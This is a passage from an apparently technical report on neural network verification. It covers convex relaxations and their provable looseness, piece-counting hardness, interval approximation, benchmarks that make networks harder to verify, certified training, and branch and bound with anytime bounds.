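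A verifier can limit computation by adding joint constraints for only a few neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) first compute ordinary bounds with adjustable slopes for the whole network. They then choose a small set of neurons with the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to split a problem into cases, since those rules are meant to find the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. They generate joint constraints for that set, use them to tighten the bounds, and repeat. The final bounds are never looser than the initial ones.

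The method was added to Marabou, an established verifier. On robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, the method solved 49% more than the basic version and took 17% less time. These figures measure verdicts reached and time taken, not how close U came to f*. The comparison covers only methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show how the method compares with other tools.

### Cutting planes

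A verifier can also add constraints without deciding in advance which neurons they will involve. It solves the current linear program and checks the point where the output is largest. If the network can't produce that point, the verifier looks for a cutting plane, which is an inequality that holds for every real run of the network but fails at that point. It adds this inequality and solves again. The search for the most violated constraint on a single neuron is one case, but a cutting plane can also combine neurons from different layers.

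Enough cuts would bring U down to f* if their form were unrestricted, but finding them is hard. An algorithm can find a missing cut in linear time for a single neuron over a box. No fast algorithm can always do so for the whole network unless P = NP, because a linear programming method could call it repeatedly to compute f* in polynomial time. In practice, verifiers generate limited families of cuts, often inside a search that also splits cases.

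Semidefinite relaxations, which rewrite each ReLU as quadratic constraints, can be tighter or looser than the triangle relaxations depending on the network, so they have no fixed place in this order. They do have ratio guarantees in special cases.

### Even the best relaxation of every layer is not enough

Suppose computing time were unlimited, and a verifier could enclose each layer, with all its neurons and their inputs, in the smallest possible convex region. For a network with one hidden layer, U would then equal f*. The output is a linear function of that layer, and a linear function over the smallest convex region reaches its maximum at a point that the network can actually produce. (Computing the region can still take exponential time, since finding f* is NP-hard for these networks.)

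Mao and colleagues prove that, for any size of gap, some network with two hidden layers has a gap at least that large, even under the best layer-by-layer relaxation. They first posted the work in 2024 and have since formalised the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

A version of their construction has one input x between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x),

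and the rest of the network computes

f = 1 − 2|u₁ − 1| − 2|u₂ − ½|,

with a second hidden layer of four ReLUs for the two absolute values.

As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The output would be positive only near (1, ½), and the path does not pass through that region. Along the path, f is 2x for x below 0, 0 for x between 0 and ½, and 2 − 4x for x above ½, so f* = 0.

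The path includes both (0, 0) and (2, 1), so any convex region that contains the path also contains their midpoint, (1, ½). At the midpoint both absolute values are 0 and f = 1. Constraints on the second layer can't remove the midpoint, because they relate that layer only to u₁ and u₂ and must hold for every (u₁, u₂) in the first layer's region, which includes the midpoint. So U is at least 1, and multiplying the output by a million makes the gap at least a million.

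The same three networks show what each kind of constraint removes:

| Relaxation | Sum of two neurons (f* = 2) | Two identical neurons (f* = 0) | Path that avoids (1, ½) (f* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle program | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each neuron over all its inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All neurons of a layer together | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole network together | 2 | 0 | 0 |

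A constraint that spans both hidden layers can rule out the midpoint, because it can relate x directly to f. But for any fixed limit on how many layers a constraint can span, we can build a deeper network whose relaxation still allows the midpoint. Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative, we can pass them through extra ReLU layers that leave them unchanged. With enough of these layers in between, no constraint spans both the path and the absolute values.

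Making the reach proportional to the depth doesn't help either. Mao and colleagues count each linear step and each set of ReLUs as a separate layer, so the network above has five layers. Inserting 55 layers in the middle that pass their inputs through unchanged gives it 60. A relaxation that is optimal for every block of 54 consecutive layers spans nine-tenths of this network at a time and still gives U ≥ 1. The same construction works for any fixed fraction of the depth less than one.

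The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to convex relaxations of limited reach, however long they run, while the hardness results rule out a guarantee of tightness from any fast sound verifier. The range-relative error can also be arbitrarily large, and the additive result extends to networks with sigmoid and tanh functions. Like the hardness results, the theorem shows that bad networks exist, but not that trained networks are among them. It also applies to a network as written, so the same relaxation may give an exact bound for a different network that computes the same function.

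### How the error grows with depth and radius

*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly error builds up when a relaxation replaces every ReLU. It measures the error as the largest distance between an output that the relaxation allows and the network's true output at the same input. The paper uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from this report, so it calls convex relaxations complete but unsound.

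That distance can be larger than the gap U − f*. In the two-neuron example, the triangles allow an output of 2 at the origin, where the network outputs 0, so the distance there is 2 while the gap is 1. The largest distance over all inputs is at least the gap, because the relaxation allows the output U at some input whose true output is at most f*.

Papamichail and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on the distance that grow exponentially with the number of layers, and they saw exponential growth in experiments on 30 random networks of increasing depth. This fits the way errors compound from layer to layer. Their relaxation takes its intervals from interval propagation, which adds to the growth, so tighter intervals would probably slow it. Some of the growth may also come from the scale of the output, because a layer that doubles its input also doubles the error, leaving the error relative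 to the output's range unchanged.

On classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the distance grew linearly with the radius of the input region. The two-neuron network behaves the same way, with a gap of r on a box of radius r around the origin. For the image classifiers, however, the probability that the relaxed output gave the wrong class rose in a step as the radius grew, approaching 1 when the region covered half of the input space.

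## Using a network whose bounds can be tight

How loose a bound is depends on how a network is written, not only on the function it computes. For example, one network sends its input along a path around the point (1, ½), and every layer-by-layer relaxation of it gives U ≥ 1 although f* = 0. It computes 2x for negative x, 0 from there to x = ½, and 2 − 4x beyond. Two neurons can compute the same function:

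f(x) = −2·ReLU(−x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

A ReLU is never negative, so plain interval arithmetic gives U = 0, which is exact.

Someone who is still choosing a network can restrict its architecture, write the function differently, or train the weights so that the bounds are tight. If the network is already finished and has to be certified, they can't replace it with one that has tighter bounds without first proving that the two agree.

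### Networks with few linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so a program can find f* exactly by listing the pieces and solving one linear program on each. In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a line (or a hyperplane, with more than two inputs). These lines cut the input region into cells. Within a cell, the first layer is linear, so the second layer's neurons also switch along straight lines, which cut the cell further. After the last layer, the network is linear on every resulting cell.

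For the two-neuron network ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), two lines cut the box into four cells. The output on these cells is 2x₁, x₁+x₂, x₁−x₂ and 0, respectively. The largest values are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so f* = 2.

Froese and colleagues show that this method takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial, for d inputs, width n and ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the lines create at most 5,051 cells. A second hidden layer of 100 neurons can cut each cell into at most 5,051 pieces, or about 25.5 million in total, which is still feasible. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the formula gives 100⁷⁸⁴ = 10¹⁵⁶⁸ steps with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. That overstates the work, because 100 neurons have only 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations. But this is still about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list.

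The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues shows that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for this problem has a running time that depends on d only through a separate factor, such as 2^d·n³. For ten inputs, that running time would be about 1,000·n³ instead of n¹⁰. The question was posed as an open problem at a 2025 conference. The paper's networks for finding a fully connected group of k differently coloured nodes have only k inputs. Under the hypothesis, the time to find such a group must grow like the number of nodes raised to a power proportional to k, however large a separate factor in k we allow. A much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would find these groups faster than this limit allows. So for a fixed depth, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, and listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method.

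Depth causes the same problem even with a single input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each time it is applied to its own output, the number of linear pieces doubles, so applying it 30 times uses 60 neurons and produces 2³⁰ pieces, about a billion. The maximum is still obviously 1, so having many pieces doesn't by itself make a maximum hard to find. But verification is NP-hard even for deep networks with one input, and Froese and colleagues prove that, under the same hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to the depth. A small input region is therefore a safe choice only if the network is also shallow.

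Some architectures avoid the dependence on depth. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minimums. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a verification algorithm for these networks whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs. The algorithm cuts the input space wherever two of the linear functions are equal. Within each cell, the order of the functions is fixed, so the network's output is a single linear function.

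If we only need an upper bound, we can do better. The maximum of a lattice network is the largest of its groups' maximums, and we can find each group's maximum with a single linear program that maximises t subject to t ≤ every function in the group. This takes polynomial time for any number of inputs. It doesn't contradict the hardness results, because rewriting an ordinary network in lattice form can require exponentially more neurons. The 60-neuron network above has a billion different linear pieces, and a lattice network representing the same function needs a separate linear function for each.

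Exact bounds can be easier to compute for convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are never negative. A convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. With d inputs, a box has 2^d corners, but the region within a fixed ℓ₁ distance of x₀ has only 2d, so 1,568 runs of a convex network give its exact maximum over such a region around a 784-pixel image. Convexity also makes the exact Lipschitz constant for ℓ₁ distance easy to compute. The slope along each input never decreases as that input grows, so it is steepest at one of the two far ends, which leaves 2d slopes to compare. For box distance, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on d.

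The restriction limits what the network can compute. If the violation score is convex, the inputs with f(x) ≤ 0 form a convex set. If such a classifier labels two photographs "cat", it can't label their average "dog".

### Rewriting the function

For any single box, we can rewrite the network so that even interval bounds are exact. The two-neuron network never exceeds 2 on its box, so 2 − ReLU(2 − f(x)) equals f(x) there. Interval arithmetic puts f between 0 and 4, so 2 − f lies between −2 and 2, its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the new output is at most 2. This lowers the upper bound from 4 to the exact maximum. But we had to know the maximum f* already to choose the constant 2, and proving that the two networks agree on the box means proving f* ≤ 2.

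The interval universal approximation theorem is a much stronger result because it covers all boxes with one network. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ, there is a network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Maximilian Baader and others proved this for ReLU networks in 2020, and Wang and colleagues extended it to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

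The building block is the kind of steep step that can also encode logical formulas. Here it starts at x = a, and a larger k makes it steeper:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(k(x − a))).

Interval arithmetic is exact for this step because each operation has only one varying input and never switches between rising and falling. It is also exact for a sum of such steps with positive heights, since they all reach their largest values at the same end of the interval. If the function rises and then falls, some heights are negative, and interval arithmetic adds extremes that no single input produces together.

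Wang and colleagues describe the general proof as a careful sum of indicator functions, which are 1 on a chosen set and 0 outside it. The proof slices the function by height. For example, if the function's values lie between 0 and 1, the levels could be 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For each level, part of the network outputs 1 where the function is above the level and 0 where it is below, apart from a narrow transition. The network then adds these outputs and multiplies the sum by 0.1.

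Suppose the function ranges from 0.32 to 0.58 on a box. The levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then contribute 1 everywhere on the box, the levels from 0.6 up contribute 0, and only 0.4 and 0.5 vary. The interval bounds on the output are therefore 0.3 and 0.5, each within 0.1 of the function's true minimum or maximum. More closely spaced levels give a smaller error.

This only works if the interval for each level is right. To ensure this, we lay a fine grid over the input space and build an indicator for every box that has its corners on the grid and on which the function stays above the level. Each indicator combines two steps per input, one for each side of its box. The level counts as reached if any indicator is 1. If the box we are asking about fits inside one of these grid boxes, that indicator is 1 on all of it, and interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of 1. Indicators for individual grid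 cells would not be enough, because on a box that covers two cells, each cell's indicator ranges from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic can't show that at least one of them is always 1.

The drawback is the number of indicators, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a grid with 10 cells per input, a box can span any of 55 intervals along each input, so two inputs allow 3,025 boxes per level, and 784 inputs allow 55⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹³⁶⁴.

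Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can convert every network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose interval bounds are within δ of the original's true range, for any fixed δ < ½. If one could, running interval propagation on the new network would estimate the original's smallest and largest outputs to within δ, which is NP-hard. The same argument applies to tighter relaxations that run in polynomial time. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network, even from a robust one.

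The theorem also allows the network to approximate the function with a small error. For some functions, no network of any size can both compute the function exactly and have exact interval bounds. The simplest example is |x|. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to earlier work.

No network that computes |x| can have a tight interval upper bound on every small box from −t to t. On such a box, |x| has a largest value of t, which it reaches at both ends. The interval upper bound is the sum of the largest values of the terms in the output. This sum equals t only if every term reaches its largest value at both ends, so each term must be flat or V-shaped around 0. At least one must be V-shaped because the output is. The same reasoning applies to the neurons that feed this term, and so on back to the first layer. But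 the first layer's only input is x, which is not V-shaped.

Triangle bounds do better, since they are exact for |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so running the network once at the corner where both inputs are largest gives its maximum on the box.

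The table shows whether every piecewise linear function of a given kind has some ReLU network with exact bounds. "Open" means that the 2023 paper left the question unanswered.

| Relaxation | One input, never decreasing | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear bounds, fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open | no |
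| Triangles | yes | yes | open | no |
| All neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last entry comes from Mao and colleagues, who also proved that layer-by-layer relaxations can be arbitrarily loose on a network as given. They show that adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons, without changing the function, can make some layer-by-layer relaxation exact. No single-neuron relaxation can be made exact this way. Computing f* can still take exponential time, because the relaxation may have to treat whole layers jointly. For the function that returns the largest of d inputs, however, Mao and colleagues found a network that needs only a much weaker relaxation, which treats neurons jointly in groups whose size doesn't grow with d.

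### An equivalent network that is harder to verify

Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that does this on purpose. It replaces stable neurons with groups that compute the same output but contain unstable neurons.

The replacement uses the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). In one of their examples, a neuron receives z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Then z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and outputs z. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with

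ReLU(ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5).

One inner neuron receives values between −1.5 and 2.5 and the other between −2.5 and 1.5, so both are unstable. At z = 4.5 the original neuron outputs 4.5, but the triangles allow any output from about 3.56 to 5.44. This looseness affects methods that track how the output depends on the input. Interval bounds on the neuron don't change, because the two inner ranges still combine to give 3 and 7.

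The small network in this example has two unstable neurons before the change and four after it, so the number of on-off combinations rises from 4 to 16.

Li and Nguyen measured the effect on problems that four leading verifiers could solve quickly. For each problem, they made a ReluSplitter version and a control version with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. They ran each version five times and used the median time. The results below are for 41 problems with fully connected MNIST networks.

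| Verifier | Mean time, relative to the original | Median | Largest | Mean for the control version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 | 1.1 |
| Marabou | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20 | 0.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66 | 1.1 |
| nnenum | 7.5 | 4.7 | 55 | 1.6 |

(The paper reports slowdowns as the ratio minus 1. The table adds the 1 back.)

The control version shows that the added neurons alone explain little of the increase. The low medians show that many problems hardly slowed down, which Li and Nguyen attribute to trivial instances where start-up takes up most of the running time. On the small aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN did not slow down on average. The largest ratios may be underestimates because each run had a time limit. Of 55 modified image-network problems on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT ran out of time, only 7 became solvable with ten times as long.

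No verifier gave contradictory verdicts on the different versions. These measurements are of running time, not of the gap U − f*, but they show that the difficulty of a verification problem depends on more than the function and the property. Ladner and colleagues list a ReluSplitter benchmark in the 2026 competition. A verifier could undo this particular change by looking for pairs of neurons whose weights are negative multiples of each other, but the earlier hardness results rule out an efficient test that recognises every equivalent network.

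### Training for tight bounds

Unlike ordinary training, certified training takes account of how easily a verifier can bound the network. It reduces a computed upper bound on the worst loss within a box around each training image. Interval propagation computes this bound through a sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so gradient descent can lower it like any other loss.

One such method, MTL-IBP, mixes this bound with an attack. For each training image, the attack finds a value A and interval propagation computes U. With two classes and the usual loss L(f) = ln(1 + e^f), the method minimises

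(1 − λ)·L(A) + λ·L(U),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and λ = 1 trains on interval bounds alone. The loss at the true maximum, L(f*), always lies between L(A) and L(U), so λ determines whether training relies more on an estimate that is too low or on one that is too high.

A small λ can still have a large effect. If A = −1 and U = 3, the attack loss is about 0.31 and the interval bound loss is about 3.05. With λ = 0.1, they contribute 0.28 and 0.30 to the total. A loose bound can therefore account for more than half of the total loss until training reduces the bound.

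Training can lower U by making the network more robust, which lowers f*, or by shrinking the gap U − f*. The gap can sometimes shrink without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a network computes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) through two neurons that are always active. Its output is 2x₁, but on a box of radius r, interval arithmetic gives a range twice as wide as the true one. Setting both weights on x₂ to zero removes the excess, and the output is still 2x₁.

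Other reductions change the function. No network computes |x| with exact interval bounds, and the general construction for coming close needs enormous numbers of neurons. A network of fixed size may therefore have to approximate the function less closely to get a small U. This is one plausible reason why certified training lowers accuracy on unmodified images, a loss that Baader and colleagues describe as severe for interval-based training. Mixing in the attack preserves more accuracy because a smaller λ reduces the pressure to shrink the interval bound, but the bounds end up looser.

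According to Baader and colleagues, training with intervals consistently gave better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though one would expect tighter relaxations to lose less accuracy. All the leading methods in 2023 used intervals, they report. They cite earlier work in which, of the relaxations examined, only intervals produced a loss with the continuity and sensitivity that gradient descent needs. They think tighter relaxations could still lead to better networks if someone solved this optimisation problem.

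Training can also target unstable neurons directly. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) encourages each neuron to stay on or stay off for all inputs near a training image. With a radius of 0.3, one of its networks kept more than half of its neurons stable, while competing training methods kept almost none stable. Its networks were also generally faster to verify. Ordinary adversarial training makes networks more robust, but in the same experiments, networks trained that way became harder to verify as the radius grew.

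Tightness gained from training applies only to the trained weights, and mainly to boxes like those used in training. A larger radius can make stable neurons unstable, and an unusual image can activate neurons that training rarely adjusted. The bound is still valid, but it may be loose. Training doesn't make every proof easy even in the intended setting, and the 2026 competition included a benchmark named "challenging certified training".

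A small gap on a network with certified training does not suggest a small gap on other networks. In the 2019 tests of the best triangle bounds, the certified error came close to the exact value on the MNIST network trained with a relaxation, but not on the adversarially trained network of the same size.

The certificate itself doesn't transfer either. Suppose f is the violation score of a network already in use, and g is that of a replacement trained to imitate it, with a tight certified bound U_g. Then

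f* ≤ U_g + the maximum of f − g on X.

Agreement on test images doesn't bound the last term, because the two networks may differ at untested points. To use the certificate for g, we would have to verify a network that computes f − g, which contains all the neurons of both.

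## Running branch and bound and stopping it early

If a network can't be changed, the remaining way to reduce U is to use more computing time. Branch and bound does this by splitting the input region into cases and bounding each case separately. A neuron's relaxation is tighter when the neuron's input covers a smaller range, so the bound for each case is usually smaller than the bound for the whole region.

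With unlimited time, branch and bound can settle any property, but many runs stop before they reach an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers with certified training. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

### The algorithm

For a violation score f on a region X, the steps are:

1. Compute an upper bound on f over all of X. Run an attack and record the largest value it finds as A. X is now the only open case.
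2. Choose an open case and split it in two. One option is to pick an unstable neuron and require its input z to be at least 0 in one child and at most 0 in the other. The other option is to cut the interval of one input in half.
3. Compute an upper bound for each child. Close the child if its bound is at most 0, or if its constraints contradict each other and no input satisfies them. Otherwise, add it to the open cases.
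4. Set U to the largest bound among the open cases. Run the network on promising inputs, such as those where a relaxation reaches its maximum, and raise A if one of them gives a larger value.
5. Stop if no open case remains, if A is positive, or if time runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

If no open case remains, U is the largest bound among the closed cases, which is at most 0, so the property holds.

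Splitting on a neuron removes its triangle, because the ReLU equals z in one case and 0 in the other. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and a linear program gives its exact maximum. With n unstable neurons, there are at most 2ⁿ such cases.

U is a valid upper bound on f over X at every step because the cases always cover X. At the start, X is the only case. When the algorithm splits a case, each of its inputs has z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 and so belongs to at least one child. Any x in X therefore lies in some case, and f(x) is at most that case's bound. That bound is at most U if the case is open and at most 0 if it is closed. U is above 0 as long as some case is open, so f(x) is at most U either way.

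U can still rise if a child's new bound is higher than its parent's. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that this happens in α,β-CROWN, which chooses new slopes for each case. Between 0.1% and 3.4% of the steps from parent to child loosened the bound, depending on the network. On a four-layer MNIST classifier, however, more than a quarter of the paths from the root to a final case contained at least one such step.

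The algorithm can prevent these increases by keeping the lower of the parent's bound and the child's own bound. The parent's bound is also valid for the child because the child's inputs all belong to the parent. Each split then replaces one bound with two that are no larger, so U never rises.

### The two-neuron example, split by split

The function f = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 2, but the linear upper bound on the whole box is 3.

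Split on the first neuron. If x₁+x₂ ≥ 0, this neuron outputs x₁+x₂, while the second keeps its upper line:

f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁−x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

This is 3 at (1, 1). If x₁+x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and f ≤ (x₁−x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The larger of the two bounds is 3, so U is unchanged.

We next split the case with bound 3 on the second neuron. If x₁−x₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₁, and otherwise f = x₁+x₂. Both are at most 2.

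| Splits so far | Bounds of the cases | U |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| first neuron | 3, 2 | 3 |
| second neuron, in the worse case | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

The split on the first neuron didn't lower U because the bound of 3 on the whole box is reached at several points. At (1, 1), the first neuron's upper line is already exact, and all the error comes from the second neuron, which outputs 0 although its line allows 1. At (1, −1), the second neuron's line is exact and all the error comes from the first. Removing either neuron's triangle removes the error at only one of these points, so the bound is still 3 at the other.

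U is the maximum of the bounds on all the cases, so it can stay the same while the search improves every bound but one. If U hasn't changed for an hour, the run may be one split away from an exact answer or many.

The number of cases can also grow exponentially on easy problems. Suppose a network adds up k copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 2k and the first bound is 3k. A copy that the search hasn't split adds 3 to the bound, so every copy needs at least one split. After that split, the copy can still reach 2 in either child, so the search can't discard either one, and the number of cases at least doubles with each copy. For 20 copies, an exact bound needs over a million cases. Treating the copies separately would take three cases each, or 60 in total.

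### What a stopped run proves

Suppose the property is that the two-neuron output never exceeds 2.5, and the run stops after the first split. The violation score then has U = 0.5, so the verdict is "unknown". But the run has proved that the output never exceeds 3, which may be enough for a user who can accept a slightly weaker limit.

The run has also closed the case x₁+x₂ ≤ 0, where the bound is −0.5. The property therefore holds on half of the box. In a larger network, the closed cases may depend on neurons deep inside it, but it is still easy to check whether a given input belongs to one of them. The user runs the network on that input and looks at which neurons are active. (The closed half of the box isn't a probability of 50% unless the inputs are spread evenly over the box.)

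A search for the largest radius at which a property holds can stop early and still give lower and upper bounds on that radius. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the largest radius proved so far and the smallest at which they have found a violating input. They stop when the two are close enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the bracket for the radius starts as 0 to 1 for the two-neuron network with an output limit of 1. The linear bound alone can't prove the property at radius 0.5, but the two splits can, so the lower end becomes 0.5. At radius 0.75 an attack finds an output of 1.5, so the upper end becomes 0.75. If the run stops here, the true radius lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If the verifier times out at some radius, both ends stay where they are.

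If the search rules out a combination of neuron states at one radius, that combination is also ruled out at any smaller radius, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues store each such combination as a logical clause, and a SAT solver checks every new case against the stored clauses. The solver may close the case at once or deduce the state of a neuron that the search hasn't split yet.

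They added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for the radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. For the remaining images, more than 800, the search still gave only a bracket wider than 0.001.

### Why tools print only "unknown"

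A verifier needs only the sign of U to reach a verdict, and it usually outputs only the verdict. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) labels a problem "unknown" whenever the bound doesn't prove the property. The algorithm in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns "true", "false" or "timeout". The annual competition awards no points for an unfinished run, however small its U, so developers have little reason to print U.

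As a result, a run that stopped at U = 0.01 looks the same as one that stopped at U = 1,000. The user can't tell whether a slightly weaker property was already proved, which parts of the region are settled, or whether the tool was still making progress. Checking a weaker limit usually requires a new run.

Readers can recover some of this information for a whole test set if a paper reports the number of timeouts. In the test of classifiers with certified training, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of the images robust for one CIFAR-10 network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider version of that network, it proved 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be the more robust of the two, even though α,β-CROWN certified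 fewer of its images.

### No schedule can be promised

The SAT network with two hidden layers shows why nobody can promise, for all networks, how long a given gap will take to close. Its maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, and the triangle relaxation gives U = 1 in both cases.

For an unsatisfiable formula, branch and bound therefore starts with a gap of 1. As soon as U falls below 1, even to 0.99, the run has proved the formula unsatisfiable. If this always happened within a known time, we could decide any formula by running the verifier for that long.

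The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies, by the sparsification lemma, that 3-SAT takes exponential time even when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. The number of neurons in such a formula's SAT network is proportional to the number of variables. So if the hypothesis holds, then for any sound verifier, U stays at or above 1 on some of these networks for a time exponential in the number of neurons.

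This rules out guarantees such as "the gap halves every hour" or "U is within 0.5 after a day". The limit of 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons does hold, but is far too large to be useful for most networks.

### A guarantee from splitting the inputs

A known Lipschitz constant gives a useful guarantee for networks with few inputs. Suppose each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and f changes by at most 10 times the distance between two points, where distance is the largest change in any one input. Cutting each input's range into 50 equal parts divides the region into 50^d boxes of side 0.02, and every point is within 0.01 of the centre of its box. So f at any point is at most 10 · 0.01 = 0.1 above its value at that centre.

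Now run the network at every centre and let A be the largest result. Then

A ≤ f* ≤ A + 0.1,

and U = A + 0.1 is a sound bound with an additive error of at most 0.1. In general, an error of δ with a Lipschitz constant of L takes about (L/2δ)^d runs.

| Inputs d | Runs of the network for error 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 312.5 million |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10¹³³² |

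Halving the error multiplies the work by 2^d. That is a factor of 4 for two inputs and about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image.

The guarantee also depends on the constant L. Overestimating L by a factor of 10 multiplies the number of runs by 10^d, and quick methods of bounding L often overestimate it. Even the true L can be very large in a deep network. The single-input network that folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself 30 times has L = 2³⁰, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes more than five billion points. This is why the grid doesn't contradict the hardness results for deep networks with one input.

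Branch and bound can do better than a fixed grid because it splits only the boxes where the bound is still positive. But it may not reach the exact maximum. If we split the two-neuron network's box into squares of side s and compute linear bounds on each, U is 2 + s/2. This gives 3 for the whole box, 2.5 for squares of side 1 and 2.25 for squares of side ½. U never reaches the exact maximum of 2, because the square at the corner (1, 1) always contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron switches. Splitting on the neurons instead divides the box exactly along this line.

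Tools choose between splitting inputs and splitting neurons based on the size of the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks. Another tool, CORA, splits both at once.

### Which neuron to split

Some splits are wasted. Suppose we add ReLU(x₃) to the two-neuron output, with x₃ between −1 and 1. The new neuron's upper line is exact at x₃ = 1, where the bound reaches its maximum, so splitting on this neuron first adds a case without lowering U. The search still has to split the other two neurons.

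According to Ren and colleagues, the common selection rules score each neuron by how much splitting on it would tighten the relaxation and how strongly it affects the output. The verifier then splits on the neuron with the highest score. These scores are estimates, and no such rule could have made the first split useful in the original two-neuron example.

Ren and colleagues save time in another way, by splitting on several neurons at once. An ordinary search computes a bound after every split, although most of the cases along a path don't close and only lead to one that does. Their method, BMiner, extrapolates from the bounds it has already computed. For example, if four splits reduce the bound from 2 to 1, it would next try the case after eight splits. If that case closes, BMiner searches backwards for the earliest case on the path that also closes. It then adds the branches it skipped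 to the list of unsolved cases.

On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, this method took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer, because a guess that goes too deep has to be corrected. It proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

Skipping cases can make the anytime bound worse, because those branches have no bounds of their own yet. To keep U valid, the search must give each skipped branch the bound of its nearest ancestor that has one. If that ancestor is the root, U stays at its starting value until the search returns to those branches.

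### Which case to open first

Much of the work on search order in 2025 aims to find violating inputs sooner. Fukuda and colleagues rank the open cases by how likely they are to contain one. In the convention used here, where a positive bound leaves the property unproved, their score for an open case is

λ · (number of splits so far)/(number of neurons) + (1 − λ) · (bound of the case)/(largest bound),

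where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A high bound suggests a violation. So does a bound that is still positive after many splits, since the relaxation has less error left to explain it.

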